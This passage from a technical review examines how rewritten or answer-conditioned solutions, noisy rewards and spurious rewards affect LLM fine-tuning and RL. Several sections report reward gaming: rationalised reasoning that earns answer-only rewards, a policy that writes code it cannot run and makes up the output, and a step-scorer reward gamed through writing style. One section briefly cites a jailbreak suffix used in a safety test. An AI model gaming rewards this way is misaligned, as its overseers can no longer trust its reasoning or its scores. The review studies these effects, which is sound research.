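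An answer check can still favour valid reasoning on average, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let α be the probability that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, β the probability that invalid reasoning does, and c the share of attempts with valid reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the expected advantages are

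valid reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

invalid reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and half the attempts are valid, these come to +0.70 and −0.70. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the result fails if invalid reasoning reaches the right answer as often as valid reasoning does, for example because of a bias the model learned earlier in training.

Rewriting raises β because the prompt contains the answer. If α is 0.98 and β is 0.9, the expected advantages in a group of only rewrites shrink to +0.17 for valid reasoning and −0.17 for invalid reasoning. In a group with one rewrite and seven failed unguided attempts, the result no longer holds. The rewrite gets an advantage of +2.65 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise, so valid reasoning averages +2.59 and invalid reasoning +2.38. Invalid reasoning gets a strongly positive advantage because GRPO compares the rewrite with the failed attempts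 and not with better rewrites.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* shows how much an answer check can miss. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to the same 935 problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with a prompt that gave the final answer and asked for a solution reaching it. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers, so a reward would have been the same whether copied or rescored. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 95.1 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when trained on the solutions written without the answer, and 78.9 percent when trained on those written with it. On the harder AIME problems, the gap was 27.2 points.

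Most of the drop in score came from asking the model to work toward the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive its solution before stating it, the MATH-500 score fell by only 4.3 points. A complete expert solution might do less damage than a bare answer, since the model would have less justification to invent.

Flawed reasoning behind right answers can persist even in ordinary training. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer check and used a larger model to judge the reasoning. Accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30 percent. Wen and colleagues saw the share of sound reasoning rise steadily in a 32-billion-parameter model, though many correct answers to easy questions still had flawed reasoning late in training.

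Ding and colleagues then tried treating flawed solutions as wrong. The final score on AIME 2024 improved, but progress was slower at first. They attribute the slower start to flawed solutions being useful while the model can't yet write sound ones. As a compromise, they settled on a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer.

This compromise would change nothing in a group with seven failures and one flawed rewrite. The seven failures would still have equal rewards, all lower than the rewrite's, so the rewrite's advantage would again be +2.65. If one of the seven attempts were a sound success, the flawed rewrite would get +0.90 and the success +2.33, instead of +1.73 each. The flawed rewrite's advantage would turn negative only in groups where sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, and a policy that needs rewrites rarely produces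 such groups.

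## Experiments that train on wrong rewards

A wrong rewrite with a copied reward is a false positive, a wrong solution that training treats as right. Several groups have deliberately added false positives to reinforcement learning and measured the effect on accuracy. Some also added false negatives, correct solutions that earn no reward. In these experiments the policy wrote its attempts without seeing an expert solution, and in many of them the wrong rewards were assigned at random. Errors in rewrites are different because the policy makes them itself, may repeat them, and makes most of them on problems it can't yet solve.

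### Random errors

According to an equation from Rad and colleagues, random reward errors only slow learning as long as J, the rate at which correct responses are rewarded minus the rate at which wrong ones are, is positive. At a J of 0.5, training should take about twice as many steps as it would without errors. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

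The prediction assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a penalty, random errors lower the final success rate no matter how long training lasts.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed unit test results, either for every response in a group or for single responses. *Checking the Checkers* gives Rad and colleagues' figures at a J of 0.3. It also reports an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues (not the team behind Hybrid Post-Training), who reversed all the rewards on some questions. The table compares scores after training with clean and corrupted rewards.

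| Experiment | Model and task | Corruption | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ang Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions reversed | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | J = 0.3, mostly false negatives | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | J = 0.3, mostly false positives | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 10% of groups reversed | 88.4 | 88.3 |
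| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 10% of single responses reversed | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 74.3 | 69.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 52.2 | 39.5 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | 52.2 | 24.9 |

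The damage depends heavily on the model and the setup. In Ang Lv's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30 percent of questions. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about six points, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

Plesner and colleagues explain why reversing whole groups does so little harm. Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens to 10 percent of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 80 percent of its size (0.9 − 0.1). A wrong rewrite gives a group a single wrong reward, which is closer to the errors that lowered performance by about two points in their experiments.

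Individual random reward errors tend to cancel out over many updates. If each wrong response has a 10 percent chance of being rewarded, 57 percent of groups with eight wrong responses will contain at least one that is rewarded. But which one is rewarded varies at random, so no wrong solution is consistently reinforced more than the others. An error that recurs across rewrites doesn't cancel out this way.

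An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors occur. Suppose 350 of 1,000 groups of eight have no correct attempt, and one attempt in each of those 350 is replaced with a rewrite. If all the rewrites get copied rewards and 40 percent of them are wrong, training rewards 140 wrong texts, less than 2 percent of all responses. Random false positives at that rate would probably do little harm. But these errors all fall in the 350 groups where the rewrite is the only text with a positive advantage, and in 40 percent of those groups it is wrong.

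### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random false positives with ones that follow a rule. The models added and subtracted decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers knew the correct reward for every response. The table gives accuracy after 500 training steps. The models started at 20.6 and 16.2 percent.

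| Wrong answers that earned a reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those within 10 percent of the right answer | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Those in responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Those in responses containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With the near-miss rule, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50, which left the model little to learn from. The two trigger words had different effects because different habits came with them. A model that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up its output.

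Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under correct rewards. The phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8 percent of responses before training. Rewarding it cut accuracy to 2 percent, because the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had a similar value (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9 percent of responses, and accuracy still reached 89 percent when it was rewarded. When a harmful phrase is rare, the correct rewards can eliminate it before the false ones make it common.

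A broken step, such as subtracting the square of the product of the roots, would usually have a negative conditional advantage too. These results suggest that ordinary training would remove that error if the policy rarely made it unaided. Rewriting weakens this protection because the guided policy can add errors to the training data that the unguided policy would almost never make.

In another respect, copied rewards should be milder, because they go only to rewrites, while the rules in this experiment rewarded a trigger wherever it appeared.

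The closest test alternated between the faulty check and a correct one. Using the correct check once every ten steps undid most of the damage from near misses and "Certainly". With "python", training still collapsed at that rate but did not collapse when every second step used the correct check. Checked attempts may therefore limit the harm from copied rewards on problems the policy sometimes solves.

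An imperfect check on the rewrites might also help a lot. When training falsely rewarded "python" only half the time, the models didn't develop a habit of using it, and their accuracy came close to that of clean training.

### The policy's own wrong answers

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the answer key, so GRPO rewarded the model for repeating its mistakes. When every answer in the key was wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME problems than after clean training. When 10 percent of the key was wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average.

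The model learned these wrong answers easily. It earned 149 percent more reward than with the correct key, and its responses became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", similar to the effect that Liu and colleagues suspected in SuperRL. With several attempts per problem, the trained model solved up to 6.1 percent fewer problems than the untrained one.

This is good evidence that a policy readily learns errors it already tends to make. But with a wrong answer key, correct solutions also go unrewarded, which doesn't happen with a copied reward. J is therefore negative on those problems, and the theory would predict harm regardless of the source of the wrong answers.

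*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is a more reassuring comparison, because correct solutions kept their reward. Its false positives were wrong programs that passed incomplete tests. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but according to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20. Three unrelated models wrote the same characteristic wrong programs before any training, so the tests rewarded existing errors rather than creating new ones. But the tasks were basic Python exercises, and trainers mostly need rewrites for problems the policy can't solve.

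### Correcting for a known error rate

A trainer who knows the error rates can make the rewards right on average. If ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29. The average reward is then 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones.

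Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction when it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore mostly used Dr. GRPO, a version without the division. With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, the correction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH from 39.5 to 45.2 percent. Training with clean rewards gave 52.2 percent.

They also estimated the error rates of real reward models from a fifth of the training data. One rewarded 2 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 39 percent of correct ones. Correcting for its errors raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5 to 59.2 percent on GSM8K. Another rewarded 53 percent of wrong programs, and correcting for its errors added at most 1.5 points.

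With fixed error rates, this correction multiplies every advantage in a Dr. GRPO group by 1/J. That strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it can't change which responses the update favors. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe another correction method as effectively a change in learning rate.

The formula is undefined for copied rewards. Every wrong rewrite gets a reward, so among rewrites ρ⁺ is 1 and ρ⁻ is 0, which makes the denominator zero. Copied rewards don't show which rewrites are wrong, so the trainer has to check the rewrites to find out.

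Corrections also do badly when errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true error rate for an answer key that was 50 percent wrong. Neither this method nor four other variants meant to stabilise training consistently improved on plain GRPO. All five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 percent below training on clean data.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Some models improve even when their rewards are wrong or random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4 percent and rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 when only answers matching a wrong label were rewarded, and 21.4 when a coin toss decided whether to reward an answer. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the wrong-label and coin-toss rewards.

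The researchers traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, 65 percent of its responses contained code, although it couldn't run the code. Responses with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without. Training on useless rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90 percent.

Just making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4 percent, while the same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Rewarding the word "python" also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it ruined both models in the arithmetic experiment. The conditional advantage can explain this difference, because writing code was associated with correct answers in the first case and wrong answers in the second.

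It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a useful habit. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. If a token starts at probability 0.9, clipping never limits its rise but stops its fall at 0.72. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but these uneven limits create a net push toward text the model already tends to write. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others by chance.

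*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from wrong rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training on spurious rewards activates memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

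Contamination may not explain all of the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains on some non-Qwen models too, and argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain them. It also points out that studies used different prompts, and that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to the prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts after training on identical responses and random rewards. Adding a short mathematics instruction to prompts made of random tokens also changed the result sharply.

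Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels behind the gain from incorrect answers and removed 16.4 percent of the examples, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. Training on the remaining labels worked no better than rewarding any response that put its answer in a box.

A Qwen2.5-Math model might therefore improve on MATH-500 after training on rewrites with copied rewards, even if the rewrites taught it nothing. A control run with random rewards or a test on a second model family would help rule this out. The spurious-reward results are compatible with the failure of Variant II in SuperRL. Smaller models gained less from random rewards, and Liu and colleagues mostly trained a general 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

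### Answer-only rewards and valid steps

Wen and colleagues found that reasoning became sounder under an answer check, while Ding and colleagues found little change. The results may differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and valid reasoning (*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, 2026).

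That measure can improve even if flawed reasoning stays just as common among correct answers. Suppose the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30 percent throughout training. If accuracy rises from 20 to 60 percent, the share of all attempts with both a correct answer and sound reasoning rises from 14 to 42 percent. This can't explain the whole difference, since Wen and colleagues also reported that sound reasoning became more common among correct answers in a larger model.

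*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studies two other properties. Reasoning is causally important if the model's answer depends on the written steps, and verifiable if those steps are explicit enough to lead someone else to the same answer. The paper finds that rewarding answers alone guarantees neither property, and that adding rewards for these properties improves both without lowering accuracy. A rewrite is especially likely to lack causal importance, because the model can take its answer from the prompt.

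Answer-only rewards work better when there is no shortcut to the answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task with two separate chains of linked points, where the model must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The model can't produce the answer in one step, and the paper proves that rewarding only the final token can teach it to follow the chain if the training data is suitable.

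A model can earn a reward on a multiple-choice question without solving it, by guessing correctly. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that a habitual preference for some options can have the same effect, and that adding options makes lucky guesses rarer.

Rewarding the steps directly has its own risks. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when a model that scores reasoning steps supplied the reward, 43 percent of the gain in reward vanished after the researchers rephrased the responses. The policy had partly learned to write in a style that the model scored highly. In another experiment, using a step scorer as the reward cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1 to 31.2 percent. The researchers avoided this drop by using the scorer only when every attempt in a group had failed. Trainers typically add rewrites to these same failed groups, so checking steps only in those groups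 might be safer than rewarding the steps of every response, although that experiment didn't include rewrites.

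## Supervised fine-tuning on rewritten solutions

Supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards, so it can't misassign them, but it trains the model to imitate every token of every accepted rewrite. It therefore reinforces false steps as much as valid ones, as the copied rewards did in SuperRL's Variant II. The main protection is filtering the rewrites before training.

### Rewriting to limit forgetting

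Yang and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) in 2024 to teach chat models new tasks without weakening their other skills. (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues gave the same name to a different method in 2026.) The model receives the task, the reference answer and the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." For mathematics, a program then compares the rewrite's final answer with the reference, and the rewrite replaces the original answer in the training data only if they match. The model is then fine-tuned on this data as usual.

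Most of the tests used Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA. The researchers trained it on OpenFunctions (writing function calls), GSM8K or MagiCoder (programming), then tested each model on function calls, GSM8K and HumanEval (Python problems). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Method | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions | Ordinary | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
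| OpenFunctions | SDFT | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | SDFT | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | Ordinary | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder | SDFT | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

After training on OpenFunctions, the HumanEval score fell from 13.4 to 9.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and rose to 15.2 with SDFT. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these scores correspond to 22, 16 and 25 solved problems. The GSM8K results are better evidence because that test has more than a thousand problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on OpenFunctions lowered the GSM8K score by eight points, while SDFT barely lowered it. SDFT helped much less after training on MagiCoder, where the function-calling score still fell by more than half.

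Yang and colleagues also sent the models harmful requests and counted safe responses by matching keywords. When they added a suffix designed to break the model's safeguards, the original model responded safely 89 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of general instructions, cut this to 27 percent. With SDFT it was 70 or 73 percent, depending on the wording of the rewriting prompt. After training on GSM8K, the figures were 55 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 66 percent with SDFT, so rewriting prevented only about a third of the drop from 89 percent.

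Helpfulness recovered more fully. GPT-4 preferred the original model's responses to an older model's 66 percent of the time. That rate fell to 23 percent after ordinary training on GSM8K but was 67 percent with SDFT. Style may explain part of the difference, since GSM8K's reference solutions are a few terse lines and a model that imitates them may give curt replies to everything.

In another test, the researchers replaced a growing share of the reference answers with rewrites. As the share rose, the model's parameters changed less during training and its scores on mathematics, safety and helpfulness improved. This fits the idea that the distribution gap causes forgetting, although rewrites also tend to be longer and more detailed than the originals.

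One of Yang and colleagues' example rewrites contains semantic drift. The question is how slicing works in Python. According to the rewrite, `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of a list and `a[1:3:2]` returns the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5. Each expression actually selects only one element. An answer check can't detect such errors, because an explanation of slicing has no final answer to compare.

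A later paper, *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit from SDFT over ordinary fine-tuning in tests on three small models and five domains, including law and science. Average accuracy in the new domains was 12.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 13.1 percent with SDFT on one model, 15.1 and 14.5 on another, and 17.1 and 17.4 on the third. With SDFT, scores on a general question-answering test were slightly lower for two models and two points higher for the other.

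Li and colleagues also identify semantic drift as a risk of rewriting. Their method accepts a rewrite only if its embedding is close enough to that of the original answer. This test would probably miss a small change to a single step. Another model then merges the rewrite with the original. Fine-tuning on the merged data raised one model's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points in three domains. Judging by the scores, the test sets probably had about 60 to 120 questions, so each gain may be a single extra correct answer.

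A model's own text can also limit forgetting without any rewriting. Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text generated by the model can replace the original pretraining data in this mix without loss of performance. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay data of this kind, generated by the unmodified Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super. Unlike rewrites, these examples do not contain solutions to the new task.

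### Solving first, then rewriting

Zhao and colleagues give the policy ten unaided attempts at each problem. If all ten fail, it gets ten more with the expert solution in the prompt. The problems came from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of school and competition mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the resulting dataset was 60 percent unaided solutions, 24 percent rewrites and 16 percent unchanged expert solutions.

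They combined this dataset with a modified loss called Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed in *On the Generalization of SFT*. The derivation starts from an identity for the gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss on one expert solution:

−∇ log π(y* | x) = −E[(1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

The average on the right is over responses y sampled from the policy, and 1[y = y*] is 1 if the response reproduces the expert solution exactly and 0 otherwise. Written this way, fine-tuning looks like reinforcement learning with a reward for an exact match, divided by the probability of the text. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that this division gives improbable solutions too much weight. They cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability p_t:

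L = −Σ sg(p_t) · log p_t

Here sg means that training treats the factor as a constant. As Wang and colleagues have pointed out, ordinary fine-tuning never performs the division, so the argument is open to question. A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores to probabilities. In practice, ordinary fine-tuning raises the expert token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raises it in proportion to p(1 − p).

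| Probability of the expert's token | Ordinary push | Dynamic Fine-Tuning push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A token that is very improbable under the policy gets a hundredth of its usual weight in the update, so training concentrates on tokens that are already fairly probable. This resembles the experiment in which Wu, Tam and colleagues skipped improbable tokens altogether. In mathematics, the new loss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 21.3 to 37.2 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 23.6 percent.

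Zhao and colleagues describe their loss as importance weighting with a denominator of 1. This is the same formula as the Dynamic Fine-Tuning loss, so their full method is Dynamic Fine-Tuning on a partly rewritten dataset. The table gives their average accuracy on the same five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.67 | 15.41 |
| Ordinary loss, expert solutions | 23.23 | 11.39 |
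| Ordinary loss, new dataset | 30.33 | 19.14 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning, expert solutions | 36.61 | 22.54 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning, new dataset | 42.03 | 24.05 |

With the ordinary loss, the new dataset added seven to eight points on each model. With Dynamic Fine-Tuning, it added 5.4 points on Qwen but only 1.5 on Llama. Changing the loss alone helped more than changing the data alone. The gains may partly overlap because both changes reduce the influence of improbable expert tokens.

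Most of the new dataset consists of unaided solutions, so these totals don't show what rewriting contributed. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

| Expert solutions replaced | Share of problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36.61 |
| With unaided solutions only | 60% | 38.83 |
| With rewrites only | 24% | 38.36 |
| With both | 84% | 42.03 |

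The rewrites alone added 1.75 points and the unaided solutions 2.2, but the rewrites replaced far fewer texts. Using both added 5.4 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. However, more than half of the rewrites' gain came from one 40-problem benchmark, AMC 2023, and accuracy on the larger OlympiadBench fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from having few problems or a single training run. Filtering the rewrites with a step check as well as an answer check would show whether flawed reasoning limited the improvement.

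### A rewriter trained with a gated reward

Wang and colleagues train their rewriter with GRPO on 50,000 problems, sampling ten rewrites of each solution and adjusting only LoRA parameters added to a frozen copy of the model. The reward for a rewrite is

r = c · (1 + λ₁ · d + λ₂ · v)

where c is 1 if the rewrite passes both the answer check and the step check and 0 otherwise, d measures how probable the rewrite is without the expert solution, and v measures how much it adds to the variety of the group. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two parts. Multiplying by c is a hard gate, because a rewrite that fails either check earns nothing.

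To compute v, the researchers embed each valid rewrite and average the distances between pairs. A rewrite earns the amount by which the average would drop without it. Suppose two of three rewrites are near copies, 0.02 apart, and the third is 0.20 from each of them. The average distance is 0.14. Removing the third rewrite would lower it to 0.02, so the third earns 0.12. Removing either near copy would raise the average to 0.20, so both near copies earn zero.

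The trained rewriter then rewrites the solutions to another 50,000 problems, and the expert solution stays in the training data if its rewrite fails a check. The rewriter produces one version of each solution, choosing the most probable token every time, so the training data never includes different rewrites of the same solution. Rewarding variety still seems to have helped, because without that part of the reward, accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 21.1 to 20.2 percent in mathematics and from 43.2 to 40.9 percent on general benchmarks. Perhaps rewarding variety kept the rewriter from using the same template for every solution.

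The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with average accuracy on three general ones. Wang and colleagues removed the mathematics questions from the general benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B math / general | Llama-3.2-3B math / general | Mistral-7B math / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 15.4 / 32.8 |
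| SDFT | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
| Solve first, then rewrite | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |
| GRPO without rewrites | 12.9 / 25.9 | 19.8 / 43.2 | 13.6 / 36.3 |

Both fixed-prompt methods forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning, but they also learned less mathematics. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, SDFT produced 32 percent of ordinary fine-tuning's gain in mathematics and 62 percent of its loss of general ability. Solving first and then rewriting produced 48 percent of the gain and 60 percent of the loss. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early might have given as good a trade-off, but the researchers didn't test this. Using the trained rewriter produced 76 percent of the gain and 26 percent of the loss. On Mistral, the trained rewriter led to a larger gain in mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning.

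To test the hard gate, the researchers tried soft shaping, which rewards probability and variety even when the rewrite is wrong. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 21.12 to 19.52 percent, and the share of rewrites that passed the checks fell by about three points. The cause may be groups in which all ten rewrites fail. These groups provide no training signal under the hard gate, but under soft shaping their rewards still differ, and GRPO scales even small differences up to full-sized advantages. The rewriter then learns to produce whichever wrong solution is most probable under the model. The size of the effect is uncertain because about two-thirds of the drop in mathematics came from AMC 2023.

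Expert solutions remained useful for the quarter of problems where rewriting failed. When Wang and colleagues dropped those problems, accuracy fell from 21.1 to 20.3 percent in mathematics but rose from 43.2 to 43.7 percent on general benchmarks.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples raises doubt about what the rewriter learned. The problem is to find the largest three-digit base-8 number that is divisible by 7. The average loss per token is 0.74 for the expert solution, 0.63 for an ordinary rewrite and 0.44 for the trained rewriter's version. The trained rewriter's version is longer than the expert solution, opens with a heading about understanding the problem, and restates the question, yet Wang and colleagues attribute its low loss partly to keeping only the essential steps. Such predictable text can lower the average loss without making the important steps any more probable.

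Training the rewriter for the 3-billion-parameter model took 38 GPU hours, compared with six for the fine-tuning. But the rewriter can be reused, and one trained only on mathematics also rewrote solutions for logic and medical questions. Accuracy on those tasks was within a point of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved, while general scores fell by about 4 percent instead of roughly 20.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

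Zhao and colleagues found that solving first and then rewriting clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics, but Wang and colleagues found that it did worse on all three models they tested. The two sets of tests do not conflict about forgetting, because Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics.

The two studies differ mainly in how well ordinary fine-tuning worked. In the first study, it lowered Llama's score from 15.4 to 11.4 percent and raised Qwen's by less than two points. In the second, it raised every model's score by three to five points. Replacing the expert solutions can help a lot if they harm the policy, but it may remove something useful if the policy learns well from them.

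The data and the length of training may explain why the expert solutions helped more in the second study. Wang and colleagues combined NuminaMath-CoT with OpenMathReasoning, whose solutions come from strong open models and may be easier to learn from than terse human ones. They also trained for about 780 updates, compared with 190 in the first study. The learning rate might explain part of the result for Qwen, where Zhao and colleagues used a rate seven times higher than Wang and colleagues used for Llama, but it can't explain the result for Llama because both studies used the same rate for their Llama models.

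The studies' testing methods may also matter. Zhao and colleagues averaged 16 responses sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so each token was drawn with the probability the model assigned it. Training a policy on its own typical wording probably makes it more certain of each token, so this kind of sampling causes fewer errors. Some of the gain could therefore come from steadier sampling instead of better reasoning. In the second study, the AMC scores in the main results are all multiples of 2.5 percent, as they would be if the model answered each of 40 problems once. Testing the first study's models with the most probable token at every step would show how much of their advantage remains.

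The second study also changed the method. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary loss instead of Dynamic Fine-Tuning, so the relevant comparison is 30.33 percent for Qwen, not the headline 42.03. They added a step check and apparently allowed one unaided attempt and one rewrite per problem instead of ten of each. Fewer attempts leave more of the original expert solutions in the dataset, which should bring the result closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The reduction in attempts is therefore unlikely to explain why the method fell behind.

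### Expanding terse human solutions

The methods so far used tens of thousands of solutions or fairly easy tasks. In *Didactic to Constructive*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) try to learn from fewer than 1,000 expert solutions to problems that the policy can't solve. Their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), addresses two problems that the paper calls shortcuts. Experts take didactic shortcuts when they leave out steps that a human reader can fill in. A model that expands the solution may then take a rationalization shortcut, a form of spurious reasoning in which it forces the derivation toward a result it has already seen.

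One training set contains 417 AIME competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 32 attempts. The other contains 669 Olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The proof problems have no final answer, so reinforcement learning that relies on checking one can't use them.

For Qwen2.5, the policy expands each solution using a prompt that forbids it to cite the reference or take any intermediate result as given. The expanded AIME solutions are about four times as long as the originals. Reasoning models such as Qwen3, which write long deliberations before answering, tend to mention the reference anyway. For these models, Mendes and colleagues therefore have the unguided model propose each token. They keep the token if the guided model gives it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise replace it with one from the guided model.

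The researchers describe no check on the expanded solutions. They rely on the loss to discourage bad steps. At every token of the expanded solution, the loss is

KL(π ‖ π_full) − γ · KL(π ‖ π_part)

where π is the policy being trained, which sees only the problem, and KL is the KL divergence between two distributions. π_full is the frozen original model with the complete expert solution in its prompt. π_part is the same frozen model with only the final answer, if there is one, and a list of numbers and expressions from the solution. It has the results without the reasoning, so it should favor jumping from one result to the next. The loss pulls the policy toward π_full and pushes it away from π_part, with γ set to 0.1.

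The token distribution that minimises this loss is proportional to

(π_full / π_part^γ)^(1/(1−γ))

Suppose π_full gives equal probability to a token that begins a derivation and one that jumps to the result, while π_part gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The minimum then favors the derivation by 56 to 44. This correction is mild, and it does not address an error to which both versions of the model assign equal probability.

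The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct use pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8 | 6.4 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
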